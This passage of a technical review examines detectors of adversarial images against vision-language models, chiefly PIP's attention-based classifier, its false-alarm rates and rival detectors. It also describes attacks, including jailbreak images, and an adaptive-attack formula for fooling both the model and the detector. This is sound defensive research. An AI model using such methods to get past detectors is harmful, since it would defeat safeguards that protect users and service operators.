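The clearest case of attention moving to a specific place comes from robotics. OpenVLA is a model that controls a robot arm using a camera image and a written instruction. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) placed a visible square in the image, covering about 5% of its area, with contents designed to disturb the encoder's output. In four sets of simulated tasks, the robot normally failed 12% to 48% of the time, depending on the set. With the square in view, it failed every time.

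Xu and colleagues then examined attention from the words of the instruction to the image, averaged over heads. On clean images, the words attended to the robot arm and other relevant objects. When the adversarial square was in the top-left corner, they attended mostly to it, in both the first and last layers of the language model. A square of random noise in the same place changed attention little. The adversarial square therefore captures attention because of its designed contents, not just because it is an unfamiliar object in the picture.

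In the first layer, the instruction words don't yet contain any visual information, so their queries are the same with and without the square. The shift in attention there has to come from the keys of the visual tokens.

The random squares still raised the failure rate to between 35% and 75%, although they changed attention little. So a model can do much worse without an obvious shift in attention, as one would expect if the values change more than the attention weights do.

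The observations differ in what the researchers measured as well as in what they found:

| Work | Model | Attention measured | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, *PIP* | InstructBLIP | First response token, fixed question | Tokens 27 and 28 differ in layer 16 |
| Zhang and colleagues, *F3* | InstructBLIP | First response token, user's question | Token 8 differs, direction unclear |
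| Kim and colleagues | Five models | All tokens | Blurred or rearranged |
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA | Instruction words | Concentrated on the adversarial square |

On this evidence, the attacks all change attention from its pattern on clean images, but in different ways. Some concentrate it on one spot and others spread it out, so a detector that checked for only one of these changes would miss the other. The form of the change seems to depend on the model and the aim of the attack, although some of the variation may come from differences in how attention was measured. Running all these attacks on one model, with one fixed question and the same row of attention weights, would show how much of the variation comes from measurement.

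Some attacks may not disturb the beginning of the answer. *Hidden Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind *PIP*) describes images designed to waste a service's computing power. The model first gives a normal answer, then continues with a long run of special tokens that the user never sees. With Qwen2.5-VL, the average output grew from 80 tokens to 1,543, while the visible answers received about the same quality rating as those for clean images (4.75 against 4.72).

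Zhang and colleagues designed the *Hidden Tail* attack to preserve the normal answer, so the first response word should usually stay the same. These images could therefore help show whether the shift in first-token attention comes from the changed visual tokens or from a changed first word. If attention still differed from the clean pattern when the first word matched, the changed visual tokens would have to be responsible. If attention looked normal, a detector based on it would miss the attack, and a changed first word would become a more likely explanation for the shifts in *F3*.

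## Can a classifier on this attention detect adversarial images?

A detector can identify adversarial images from a change in attention even if its cause is unknown, as long as the change is regular enough to learn from examples. Zhang and colleagues built such a detector, PIP, named after the attention patterns of irrelevant probe questions.

### How PIP works

For InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B, training the detector takes four steps:

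1. Take 5,000 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, each with a question about it.
2. Attack each photograph with PGD, using 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The attack targets the language model's output for the photograph's own question.
3. Ask the model "Is there a clock?" about all 10,000 images, clean and adversarial, and record its first-token attention, keeping only the maximum over heads (1,024 numbers per image).
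4. Train a support vector machine (SVM), a simple kind of classifier, to separate the two groups.

A linear SVM multiplies each of the 1,024 numbers by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. If $z(x)$ is the list of numbers for image $x$, the detector raises an alarm when $w\cdot z(x)+b>0$, where $w$ holds the coefficients and $b$ is a constant. In its standard form, training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

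$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\;1-t_i\,(w\cdot z(x_i)+b)\bigr),$$

where $t_i$ is $+1$ for an adversarial image and $-1$ for a clean one. The sum penalises images that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The first term keeps the coefficients small, which leaves a wide gap between the groups, and $C$ sets the balance between the two aims.

Generating the attacks takes most of the computation, with 100,000 gradient computations (5,000 images times 20 steps), but the defender does this only once per model. After that, each user image needs one extra inference, in which the model answers the clock question and the SVM classifies the resulting attention. A detector trained on one model doesn't work on another because the attention tensors differ in size and pattern, so Zhang and colleagues train a new SVM for each model.

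### Why ask about a clock?

The SVM's training labels mark each image as clean or adversarial, regardless of whether it contains a clock. The SVM doesn't take the model's reply to the probe question as input, so a wrong reply doesn't impair detection as long as the attention still differs between clean and adversarial images.

If the question is fixed, InstructBLIP's visual tokens vary only with the image, and the defender doesn't need to know which question the attacker had in mind.

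The reply could still influence the attention if the weights come from the first response token. Few everyday photographs show a clock, so most clean images should get a "no". If the attacks turned many of these replies into "yes", the SVM might partly be detecting the changed reply. Testing the SVM only on images that get a "no" would check this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the replies.

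They also don't compare the probe with the obvious alternative of training the same SVM on attention under users' own questions. A fixed question could plausibly help, but they don't measure its benefit. They also don't properly test the claim that the choice of question hardly matters. They picked the clock question at random and later added two more, but they report results for those two only in combination with the first.

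### Results on InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B

The main test uses 1,000 clean COCO photographs and 1,000 adversarial ones made in the same way as the training images. PIP caught 965 of the adversarial images, a recall of 96.5%, with a precision of 98.97%. These two numbers are enough to work out the false alarms. If $TP$ is the number of adversarial images caught and $P$ is the precision, then

$$\text{false alarms}=TP\left(\frac1P-1\right)=965\left(\frac{1}{0.9897}-1\right)\approx 10 .$$

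The table applies this formula to every test of the same SVM that used equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. The counts also agree with the accuracy figures in the paper.

| Images | Attack | Caught, out of 1,000 | Precision | False alarms per 1,000 clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | PGD on the output, 2/255 | 382 | 97.45% | 10 |
| COCO | PGD on the output, 4/255 | 828 | 98.81% | 10 |
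| COCO | PGD on the output, 8/255 | 965 | 98.97% | 10 |
| COCO | PGD on the output, 16/255 | 985 | 98.99% | 10 |
| COCO | C&W on the output | 978 | 98.99% | 10 |
| COCO | PGD on the encoder, 8/255 | 1,000 | 90.91% | 100 |
| ImageNet | PGD on the output, 8/255 | 938 | 90.37% | 100 |
| ImageNet | C&W on the output | 958 | 90.55% | 100 |
| ImageNet | PGD on the encoder, 8/255 | 1,000 | 90.91% | 100 |

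The SVM was trained to recognize only attacks on the language model's output, but it detected every image from the attacks on the vision encoder. This fits the attention charts, where the encoder attack changed attention at the 27th token more than the output attack did. Pushing the encoder's features as far as possible from their clean values seems to change the attention more than an attack that only has to make the answer wrong.

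Recall was slightly higher on C&W attacks than on PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255, but the C&W images may have been changed more. Zhang and colleagues ran C&W for 50 steps of 2.55/255 and give no cap on the total change, so the result doesn't show that C&W is easier to detect at equal strength. Both attacks also use gradients of the same model's output, which makes this a weak test of whether PIP can detect an unfamiliar attack.

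For ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by the object they show, Zhang and colleagues took one image from each of 1,000 classes and asked the model whether the image showed the object its class names. The correct answer was always "yes", so every attack on the output pushed the model away from "yes". PIP caught 93.8% of the PGD images, although the SVM was trained only on COCO. The ability to detect attacks thus carries over to another source of photographs much better than the low false-alarm rate does.

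PIP's recall falls steeply for weak attacks. At 2/255, it missed 61.8% of the adversarial images, so an attacker who didn't know about the detector could often evade it just by making smaller changes. Some of the missed images may not have fooled the model, since Zhang and colleagues count every attacked image as adversarial and don't report how many attacks succeeded. But weak attacks can do damage. In the *SmoothShift* experiments, a budget of 4/255 was enough to cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's VQA score by more than half, and at that budget PIP missed about one image in six on InstructBLIP.

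### Two numbers are enough for 87.6%

An SVM with 1,024 coefficients is hard to interpret, so Zhang and colleagues also trained a decision tree of depth 2. Such a tree classifies an image by comparing one attention weight with a threshold, then making a second comparison that depends on the result. This tree used only two of the 1,024 attention weights. On 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial COCO images, its accuracy was 87.6% and its recall was 90.2%.

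Two of the 1,024 attention weights therefore contain most of the signal, at least for PGD attacks on this model, so it is not just a faint pattern spread across all of them. The tree would still make a poor detector, because it flagged 150 of the 1,000 clean images, 15 times as many as the SVM. With only 100 adversarial images to find, its precision was 37.76%. The other 1,022 weights mainly help distinguish unusual clean images from attacked ones.

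Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the two groups are linearly separable. Strictly, that would mean a linear classifier could divide them without errors. The SVM made 45 errors on the 2,000 test images, so "nearly linearly separable" is more accurate.

### Other models and black-box images

Zhang and colleagues repeated the COCO test on six more models from the BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP families, all with 32 visual tokens. They also tested four InstructBLIP models on images from a black-box attack, which is closer to what a public service would face.

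Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, designed that attack to mislead Google's chatbot Bard without access to its parameters. They optimised each image against three public vision encoders at once, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 500 iterations, to move its features away from those of the original. Bard then got the main object wrong for 22% of the images, Bing Chat for 26% and Baidu's ERNIE Bot for 86%. Dong and colleagues tested 100 images, but the name of an image set in their code repository, *Attack Bard* (2023), suggests that it contains 200, the number in the PIP test.

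The table gives PIP's results on both kinds of image. Its false-alarm rates are again recomputed from recall and precision.

| Model | Recall, COCO | False-alarm rate, COCO | Recall, black-box | False-alarm rate, black-box test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-7B | 96.5% | 1.0% | 100% | 5.5% |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-13B | 98.2% | 1.2% | 98.5% | 4.0% |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XL | 96.0% | 3.8% | 100% | 11.0% |
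| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XXL | 96.9% | 2.5% | 98.0% | 10.5% |
| BLIP-2, OPT-2.7B | 95.2% | 3.6% | not tested | not tested |
| BLIP-2, OPT-6.7B | 95.4% | 4.2% | not tested | not tested |
| BLIP-2, FlanT5-XL | 91.7% | 5.1% | not tested | not tested |

PIP works on all seven models, including those whose language model has a separate encoder, such as FlanT5. The Vicuna-7B version has an unusually low false-alarm rate. Only the 13B version comes close, and the other five flag 25 to 51 of every 1,000 clean COCO images.

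Recall on the black-box images is less impressive than it first seems, even though the SVM was not trained on this attack. One of the three encoders that Dong and colleagues attacked was BLIP-2's, and InstructBLIP is BLIP-2's direct successor, so the images were "black-box" for Bard much more than for the models in the PIP test. They also had twice the perturbation budget of the training images and came from an attack on encoder features, a type that PIP had detected every time. The other results therefore suggest that recall should be close to 100% here. A harder test would use images optimised only on unrelated encoders, with a smaller budget.

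### Where the false alarms come from

Zhang and colleagues found a false-alarm rate of 10% for the encoder attack on COCO, compared with 1% for the output attack. They attribute this to the mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing.

That explanation can't be right as it stands. False alarms come from clean images, so after training, their number depends only on the SVM and the clean images. Zhang and colleagues state that they used the same SVM throughout these tests. Testing on different adversarial images can change the recall, but it can't raise the number of false alarms from 10 to 100.

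C&W attacks also differ from the training attack, and the COCO count stays at 10 false alarms with them. The false-alarm rate rises when the clean photographs come from another collection. Every ImageNet test gives 100 false alarms per 1,000 clean images (10%), whatever the attack. The black-box test uses photographs from a third collection, made for a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, and the rate there is 5.5% for Vicuna-7B. For all four InstructBLIP models in that test, false alarms are roughly three to six times as common as on COCO.

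The one remaining COCO row, with 100 false alarms, is identical to the ImageNet row for the same attack in every figure the paper gives, both with 1,000 adversarial images and with 100. A likely explanation is that the ImageNet results were put in the COCO table by mistake, or that the clean images in that test came from ImageNet. A later table in the paper, for a version of PIP with three probe questions, supports this. There, the encoder attack and the output attack each give 12 false alarms on COCO and 57 on ImageNet.

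So the change of image source is the more likely cause of the high false-alarm rate. This is an inference from the published numbers, and Zhang and colleagues haven't confirmed it. It's also unclear which property of the photographs matters. ImageNet and COCO pictures may differ in resolution, compression or composition, and any of these could shift the attention weights.

The remedy depends on which of the two explanations is right. If the problem is mismatched attacks, the defender should train on a wider range of attacks. If the problem is the source of the images, the defender needs a wider range of clean photographs, preferably ones that the service's own users send. Raising the alarm threshold until few of those photographs trigger it would also help, but the classifier would then miss more adversarial images. The paper reports a single threshold for each SVM, so one can't tell how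 many more it would miss.

### Asking three questions

To reduce false alarms, Zhang and colleagues add two probe questions, "Is this in the United States?" and "Is this photo an action shot?", and train an SVM for each. On COCO, an image counts as adversarial if at least two of the three SVMs flag it. On ImageNet, all three must flag it.

On COCO, the vote makes no meaningful difference. False alarms go from 10 to 12 per 1,000 clean images, and recall on the output attack goes from 96.5% to 96.8%. The paper reports an improvement on COCO only because it compares the vote with the doubtful row of 100 false alarms. On ImageNet, false alarms fall from 100 to 57, and recall falls from 93.8% to 90.3%. The vote therefore wrongly flags 43 fewer clean images but misses 35 more adversarial ones.

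If the three detectors were independent and each flagged 10% of clean ImageNet photographs, all three would agree on about 1 photograph in 1,000. Instead, they agreed on 57 in 1,000. The rates for the two added questions on their own aren't in the paper, but if they are near 10%, mostly the same photographs look adversarial whichever question the model gets, and more questions of this kind would help little.

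The number of inferences the vote needs is also less clear than it seems. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the two extra questions only about images that the clock question has already flagged, which would keep the average close to one inference per image. Under that procedure, the vote could not flag more images than the clock question alone. On COCO it flagged more, both clean and adversarial, so those results must come from asking all three questions about every image. The two procedures are equivalent under the stricter ImageNet rule, which requires all three questions to raise an alarm, because an image that passes the clock question can't be flagged.

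Zhang and colleagues used the lenient rule where false alarms were rare and the strict one where they were common. A public service could not do the same, because it receives photographs from many sources and would have to settle on one rule for all of them.

### A million images

Precision falls when attacks are rare. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that this makes the false-alarm rate the limiting factor for a detector of computer break-ins.

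The general formula, which Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, apply to a different kind of detector, is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, $R$ is the recall and $F$ is the false-alarm rate. Suppose a service receives a million images, of which 1,000 are adversarial. With PIP's measured rates for PGD attacks on the output, the alarms would look like this:

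| Rates from | Adversarial images caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, one question | 965 | 9,990 | 8.8% |
| COCO, two of three questions | 968 | 11,988 | 7.5% |
| ImageNet, one question | 938 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| ImageNet, all three questions | 903 | 56,943 | 1.6% |

A reviewer would go through about ten harmless images for each adversarial one at the COCO rates, and more than a hundred at the ImageNet rates. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could flag no more than about one clean image in 1,000, which is a tenth of its best measured rate.

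A test with 1,000 clean images is too small to establish a rate that low. Ten false alarms in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 1.8%, or roughly 5,000 to 18,000 false alarms in this example. Even with no false alarms in 1,000 clean images, the true rate could still be 0.3%.

Abbasi and colleagues measured the same effect in detectors that check records of AI agents' tool use for signs of hijacking. When 2% of sessions were attacks, one detector ranked attacked sessions above harmless ones fairly well but still raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision at that attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions were difficult cases. The difference between COCO and ImageNet matters for PIP in a similar way, because a detector's precision depends on which clean inputs it receives.

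To their credit, Zhang and colleagues vary the share of adversarial images in their tests, unlike the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited. But the lowest share in the PIP tests is 100 in 1,100, about 9%, which is still very high for a public service.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does with a flagged image. If it refuses to answer, it would turn away one in a hundred ordinary photographs like those in COCO, and one in ten from a source like ImageNet. Many more false alarms could be acceptable with a milder response, such as cleaning the image and then answering.

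### Adaptive attackers and other gaps

None of the attacks in these experiments were designed to evade the detector. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) does test its own detector against attacks of that kind. Its detector examines the responses an image produces across a range of text prompts.

An adaptive attack on PIP would be easy to set up. The SVM's score is a weighted sum of attention weights, and an attacker with the model's parameters can compute how each of those weights responds to each pixel. The attacker could then solve

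$$\max_{u}\ \mathcal{L}(u;\,q,\,y)-\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\;w\cdot z(u)+b\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|u-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

The first term makes the model's answer wrong, as before. The second penalises any image that the SVM would flag, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to evading detection. Each step would need one pass for the user's question and another for the probe question, which roughly doubles the computation the attack needs. An attacker who doesn't have the SVM's coefficients could train a similar SVM using the published method.

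Keeping the probe question secret might not help much. The three SVMs tend to flag the same clean photographs, which suggests that they respond to similar features of the attention, so an image that evades one may well evade the others. It would take an experiment to find out whether an attacker can fool the model and the SVM at once within 8/255, because the two goals may require conflicting changes to the pixels.

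The SVM's training data contain only original photographs and images produced by attacks. They include no images with harmless changes, such as compression or random noise, so the SVM may have learned to recognise altered images in general.

The paper also doesn't compare PIP with any other detector. Attacks on the image change the visual tokens before they change the attention, so a classifier on the visual tokens themselves might do just as well without any probe question. The experiments show that first-token attention contains enough information to detect these attacks, but not that it is the best signal for detecting them.

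All seven models use a Q-Former, so the paper doesn't show whether PIP works on patch-token models, whose attention is harder to fit into such a classifier. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a later test of PIP on a patch-token model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

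## Do the detection results hold up in tests by others?

Only one published paper appears to have run PIP independently. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, from May 2026, uses it as a baseline for a new detector, SAEgis. The experiments use Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so they also test PIP outside the Q-Former family.

### PIP on a patch-token model

The images come from three collections: NIPS17, the 2017 competition set that Zhang and colleagues also used in their black-box test; LLaVA-Instruct, which contains ordinary photographs; and Medical, which contains medical images. For each collection, the SAEgis researchers used 800 clean images for training, 100 for setting the alarm threshold and 100 for testing. With each attack, they also made 100 adversarial images for training and 100 for testing.

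All three attacks create the adversarial image using other models and rely on it to mislead the target model too. Dong and colleagues used SSA-CWA against Bard. M-Attack and FOA-Attack are newer and stronger. M-Attack randomly crops and resizes the images during optimisation, and FOA-Attack matches both local and global image features. The main text doesn't report the perturbation budgets or how often the attacks fooled Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

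The table gives PIP's recall when the training and test images come from the same attack.

| Training images → test images | SSA-CWA | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 → NIPS17 | 95% | 87% | 85% |
| LLaVA-Instruct → LLaVA-Instruct | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Medical → Medical | 93% | 90% | 92% |
| NIPS17 → Medical | 90% | 88% | 84% |
| LLaVA-Instruct → Medical | 89% | 86% | 83% |
| Medical → NIPS17 | 91% | 57% | 67% |
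| Medical → LLaVA-Instruct | 48% | 34% | 28% |

Within one collection, PIP caught 92.4% of the adversarial images on average, so the method works on a patch-token model. But each figure in the table is based on only 100 adversarial images. A measured recall of 90% could mean a true recall of about 83% to 94%, so small differences between figures could be due to chance.

PIP may also have had too little training data. Zhang and colleagues trained their SVM on 10,000 images. If PIP received the same images as SAEgis, its SVM learned from only 900, 100 of them adversarial, even though a patch-token model usually produces many more attention weights per image. The main text doesn't give the probe question or explain how the researchers converted the attention for images of different sizes to the same length. A more careful version of PIP might do better.

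PIP lost only a few points when it was trained on ordinary photographs and tested on medical images. It lost much more in the opposite direction, with recall on LLaVA-Instruct falling to between 28% and 48%. That direction is less likely in practice, because a public service would normally train on ordinary photographs. The paper does not test transfer between NIPS17 and LLaVA-Instruct, which would be the closest match to the move from COCO to ImageNet in the original experiments.

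The researchers also trained PIP on SSA-CWA and tested it on the two newer attacks, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. On NIPS17, recall fell from 87% to 71% for M-Attack and from 85% to 64% for FOA-Attack. On LLaVA-Instruct it fell by 3 and 5 points, respectively, and on Medical it didn't change. M-Attack and FOA-Attack produce very similar perturbations, so testing on both is little more than testing on one unfamiliar attack.

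### Exactly two false alarms every time

PIP's precision and recall imply two false alarms per 100 clean images in each of the 27 tests. In the worst test, for example, it caught 28 adversarial images with a precision of 93.3%, which means two of its 30 alarms were false.

That regularity is suspicious. According to the SAEgis paper, the researchers chose each threshold so that 2% of a separate set of clean images would exceed it, then applied it to the test images. The number of false alarms should then vary, especially when the test images come from another collection. It does vary for the strongest version of SAEgis, from 0 to 22. A likely explanation is that the researchers set PIP's threshold on the clean test images instead, although they don't report doing so.

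If so, PIP's average precision of 96.8% on new collections is no evidence that its false-alarm rate stays low there. The original false-alarm rate rose from 1% on COCO to 10% on ImageNet, and this experiment can't show whether the same happens on Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

The low recall figures, however, become more informative, because a threshold set on the new clean images already corrects for a general rise or fall in the SVM's scores. When PIP still misses 72 of 100 adversarial photographs, many of them must score in the same range as clean ones, and moving the threshold can't separate them without many more false alarms.

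### Signals from before the language model

SAEgis and the paper's other baseline use hidden states instead of attention.

The baseline averages these vectors separately over the clean and adversarial training images, then compares a test image with the two averages. Its one-layer version uses the output of the connecting module, which is essentially the visual tokens. The three-layer version adds two early layers of the vision encoder.

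SAEgis uses the same layers but first passes the vectors through a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to reconstruct each vector from a few active "features", here 64 out of 32,768. If $a_{i,t}(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ at visual token $t$, and $n_i(x)$ is the number of visual tokens where that feature is active, the feature's score for image $x$ is

$$\text{score}_i(x)=\max_t a_{i,t}(x)\cdot\log\bigl(1+n_i(x)\bigr).$$

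The researchers select the 256 features whose average score rises most from clean to adversarial images. SAEgis flags an image as adversarial when the average number of these features active per visual token exceeds the threshold.

All three layers lie before the language model, so these detectors need no probe question. They can also use information that attention discards. A perturbation may leave a fine texture that is obvious in the first encoder layer but hardly changes how well the visual tokens' keys match one query. SAEgis selects largely the same features from that layer for all three attacks, while the features it selects from deeper layers differ more.

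The next table shows average recall, with the false alarms recomputed from precision and recall. The last column shows results for detectors trained on SSA-CWA and tested on the other two attacks.

| Detector | Recall, same collection | False alarms per 100 | Recall, new collection | False alarms per 100 | Recall, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | 92.4% | 2.0 | 70.4% | 2.0 | 83.2% |
| Hidden states, one layer | 88.4% | 1.6 | 92.5% | 59.0 | 43.0% |
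| Hidden states, three layers | 98.6% | 2.4 | 99.9% | 47.4 | 96.8% |
| SAEgis, one layer | 89.9% | 1.7 | 85.3% | 7.5 | 40.7% |
| SAEgis, three layers | 97.0% | 2.2 | 96.2% | 7.8 | 95.8% |

The averages for new collections aren't a fair comparison because the methods have different false alarm rates. The three-layer hidden-state baseline catches almost all the adversarial images in these collections, but only because it also flags nearly half of the clean ones. SAEgis has almost four times as many false alarms as PIP.

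A fairer comparison uses only the tests in which a rival method raised no more than two false alarms, the number PIP raised. Three-layer SAEgis did so in five of the twelve tests on new collections, and its recall was higher than PIP's in all five, by 2 to 10 points in four of them and by 52 points in the fifth. Within one collection, the three-layer hidden-state baseline raised no more than two false alarms in seven of nine tests, and it caught at least as many adversarial images as PIP in all seven.

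Several choices still favour SAEgis. The researchers trained its autoencoders on 500,000 additional samples. They also chose its layers and its 256 features based on results for FOA-Attack, with NIPS17 as the training set and Medical as the test set. This is one of the twelve tests they report. They describe no similar tuning for PIP.

Attention does best in the comparison with the one-layer baseline, which uses only the visual tokens. On NIPS17, the baseline caught only 4% and 3% of the images from the two unfamiliar attacks, while PIP caught 71% and 64%. In this simple form, the visual tokens alone are therefore a worse signal than attention when the attack changes. But PIP uses every layer of the language model and a trained SVM, whereas the baseline only compares averages from one layer, so the advantage may not come from attention itself.

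### Does attention add anything to hidden states?

The model computes each attention weight from the hidden states of the layer below, so in principle the weights contain no information about the image that those states lack. The weights also leave out the value vectors.

A simple classifier may still find a pattern more easily in the attention weights than in the hidden states. Computing each weight involves multiplying a query by a key and then taking an exponential, which a linear classifier on hidden states can't do. Experiments are needed to find out whether this helps.

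NEARSIDE, an early detector based on hidden states, is a natural point of comparison. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector*, take the final-layer hidden state of the last prompt token. With $E$ for this vector, they compute one direction from $n$ pairs of adversarial and clean inputs:

$$D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(E_i^{\text{adv}}-E_i^{\text{clean}}\bigr),\qquad \text{alarm if}\quad E\cdot\frac{D}{\|D\|}>t .$$

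The threshold $t$ is the average projection over all training inputs. Detection needs only the model's normal pass over the user's prompt.

NEARSIDE reached an average accuracy of 83.1% on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4. On one LLaVA test set, it caught only 43% of the adversarial inputs, although 97.7% of its alarms were right. With a different threshold, it would have caught 87.6%, but Huang and colleagues found that threshold by looking at the test results. The accuracy tests compared NEARSIDE only with JailGuard, which compares a model's answers for altered copies of an image. JailGuard's accuracy was between 46% and 58%, close to guessing, so doing better than JailGuard is weak evidence that NEARSIDE works well.

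These numbers can't be compared with PIP's, because the images are jailbreaks, designed to make the model produce harmful text. Huang and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model responded harmlessly to the clean image and harmfully to the adversarial one. Their direction in the hidden state may therefore partly reflect whether the model is about to comply with a harmful request. An attack that only changes the model's answer from "blue" to "green" might barely move the hidden state in that direction.

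No later paper found so far runs NEARSIDE itself. The hidden-state baseline in the SAEgis paper draws on it, but uses layers before the language model and makes a different comparison.

Another study of jailbreaks, *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025), tested detectors on a type of attack absent from their training data. Detectors that used the target model's internal states did better than classifiers that used the output of a separate model, FLAVA. This supports looking inside the target model, at least for jailbreaks, but it isn't evidence for using attention in particular.

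None of these papers compares the same classifier trained on the attention weights, on the hidden states of the same tokens and layers, and on both together, so there is no evidence yet that attention adds anything to the hidden states. This comparison would be a direct test: if the combination did no better than the hidden states alone, attention would be redundant for detection. The three-layer results suggest that attention isn't the strongest signal available.

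### Two papers that cite PIP without running it

Two other 2026 papers on detecting adversarial images mention PIP but don't test it. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) groups it with detectors studied mainly on jailbreaks, although Zhang and colleagues tested it on attacks that cause wrong answers.

VALD is based on the observation that adversarial images are fragile. It makes ten slightly altered copies of an image by cropping, masking pixels, blurring or compressing it, and measures how similar the vision encoder's output remains. If the outputs are similar enough, the model answers as usual. Otherwise, the model describes the original and all ten copies, and VALD raises an alarm if the descriptions differ too much.

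On 1,000 COCO images, VALD wrongly flagged 4.0% of the clean images with LLaVA-1.5-7B, 4.6% with MiniGPT-v2 and 7.0% with Qwen3-VL-4B. Recall was above 99% on the first two models and between 91.2% and 98.7% on Qwen3-VL-4B. The main results list a precision of 100% for every attack because those test sets contained only adversarial images, which made false alarms impossible. When Kadvil and colleagues used a test set in which 95% of the images were clean, precision on LLaVA-1.5-7B fell to about 57%.

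VALD and the SAEgis paper both use M-Attack, but with different models, images and false-alarm rates, so their results can't be used to tell whether VALD or PIP detects attacks better. VALD has the practical advantage of needing only clean images to set its thresholds, but those thresholds don't transfer perfectly. With thresholds set on COCO, VALD flagged more clean images from another collection, Flickr8k, than from COCO.

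Vashagh and Razavi-Far couldn't have run PIP on their models, because PIP uses the first token of a generated answer and their models only match images with captions. Their detector compares each image with 70 general text prompts about subjects such as animals, vehicles and food. It summarises the similarities in 43 numbers, some of which record how the similarities change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small neural network then uses these numbers to classify the image.

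The results below are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random adversarial image gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. Detectors trained only on PGD attacks reached 90.1% to 99.8% on four other attacks. But a much simpler detector based on the model's confidence did better on some tests. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, it beat the new detector on four of five attacks with one of the encoders.

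The measurements of stability under small changes were the most useful addition to the detector. In a test with PGD on CIFAR-10, another collection of small images, they raised recall from 74.1% to 88.3% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. This agrees with VALD's premise and with the finding in *SmoothShift* that a three-pixel shift can undo an attack. PIP doesn't use this fragility because it examines only one version of each image. Comparing the attention before and after a small shift might improve PIP.

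### Attackers who know about the detector

The SAEgis paper tests PIP only against attacks that don't target the detector, and a search found no published adaptive attack on PIP. *F3* includes an adaptive test, but it targets the repair method. SAEgis, VALD and NEARSIDE also lack a test in which the attacker optimises against the detector. Many detectors for image classifiers worked well against ordinary attacks but failed once attackers optimised against the detector as well as the classifier.

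Vashagh and Razavi-Far provide the closest evidence. They generated new adversarial images for each detector, using an attack that took the detector into account. The table compares their detector's AUC on these images with its AUC on ordinary attacks. All results are for CIFAR-10, with slightly different versions of the same encoder. The Flow attack warps the image slightly instead of adding noise.

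| Attack | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker targets the detector |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.9% | 82.4% |
| C&W | 99.6% | 78.6% |
| Flow | 99.9% | 76.9% |

An AUC of 76.9% means that in nearly one of four random pairs of a clean and an adversarial image, the detector rates the clean one as more suspicious. Four older detectors based on distances between image vectors did worse, with AUCs of 61.7% to 78.4% on CIFAR-10 and one other dataset. The paper doesn't give the formula for the adaptive attack or report how often the resulting images still fooled the model, so a better attack might lower these figures further.

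VALD's experiments also show that part of a defence can fail when an attack happens to anticipate it. M-Attack uses random crops during optimisation, and cropping did not help against it. Captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B had a similarity of 0.360 to the correct ones with no defence and 0.359 with cropping alone. With random masking of pixels, which M-Attack doesn't anticipate, the similarity rose to 0.687. Kadvil and colleagues measured the repaired captions here, not detection, but VALD's detector relies on the same kinds of changes to the image.

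An adaptive attacker on PIP could adjust 338,688 colour values in a LLaVA-1.5 image and, to evade detection, would only need to keep the SVM's score below the threshold. The attacker might also be able to change the answer mainly through the value vectors, which PIP doesn't examine. A convincing test would fix the threshold beforehand on separate clean images, then count the images that both fool the model and escape detection.

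## What else changes the same attention?

First-token attention depends on how the model processes the image and the question, so it can change without an attack. The model may misread an ordinary photograph, someone may have tampered with the model, or a phone may have compressed the picture. If these causes produce the same pattern as an attack, a detector will raise false alarms, and it could score well in tests without distinguishing attacks from these other causes.

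### Mistakes about ordinary photographs

Multimodal models often report objects that aren't in the picture or get the details wrong, which researchers call hallucination. *DHCP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), from the same group as PIP and F3, detects these mistakes using almost the same measurement. It takes the attention from the generated tokens to the visual tokens in every layer and head, and averages it over the response. A yes/no answer is a single token, so for such questions the average is just first-token attention. *MHSA* (Ding, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, defines it that way.

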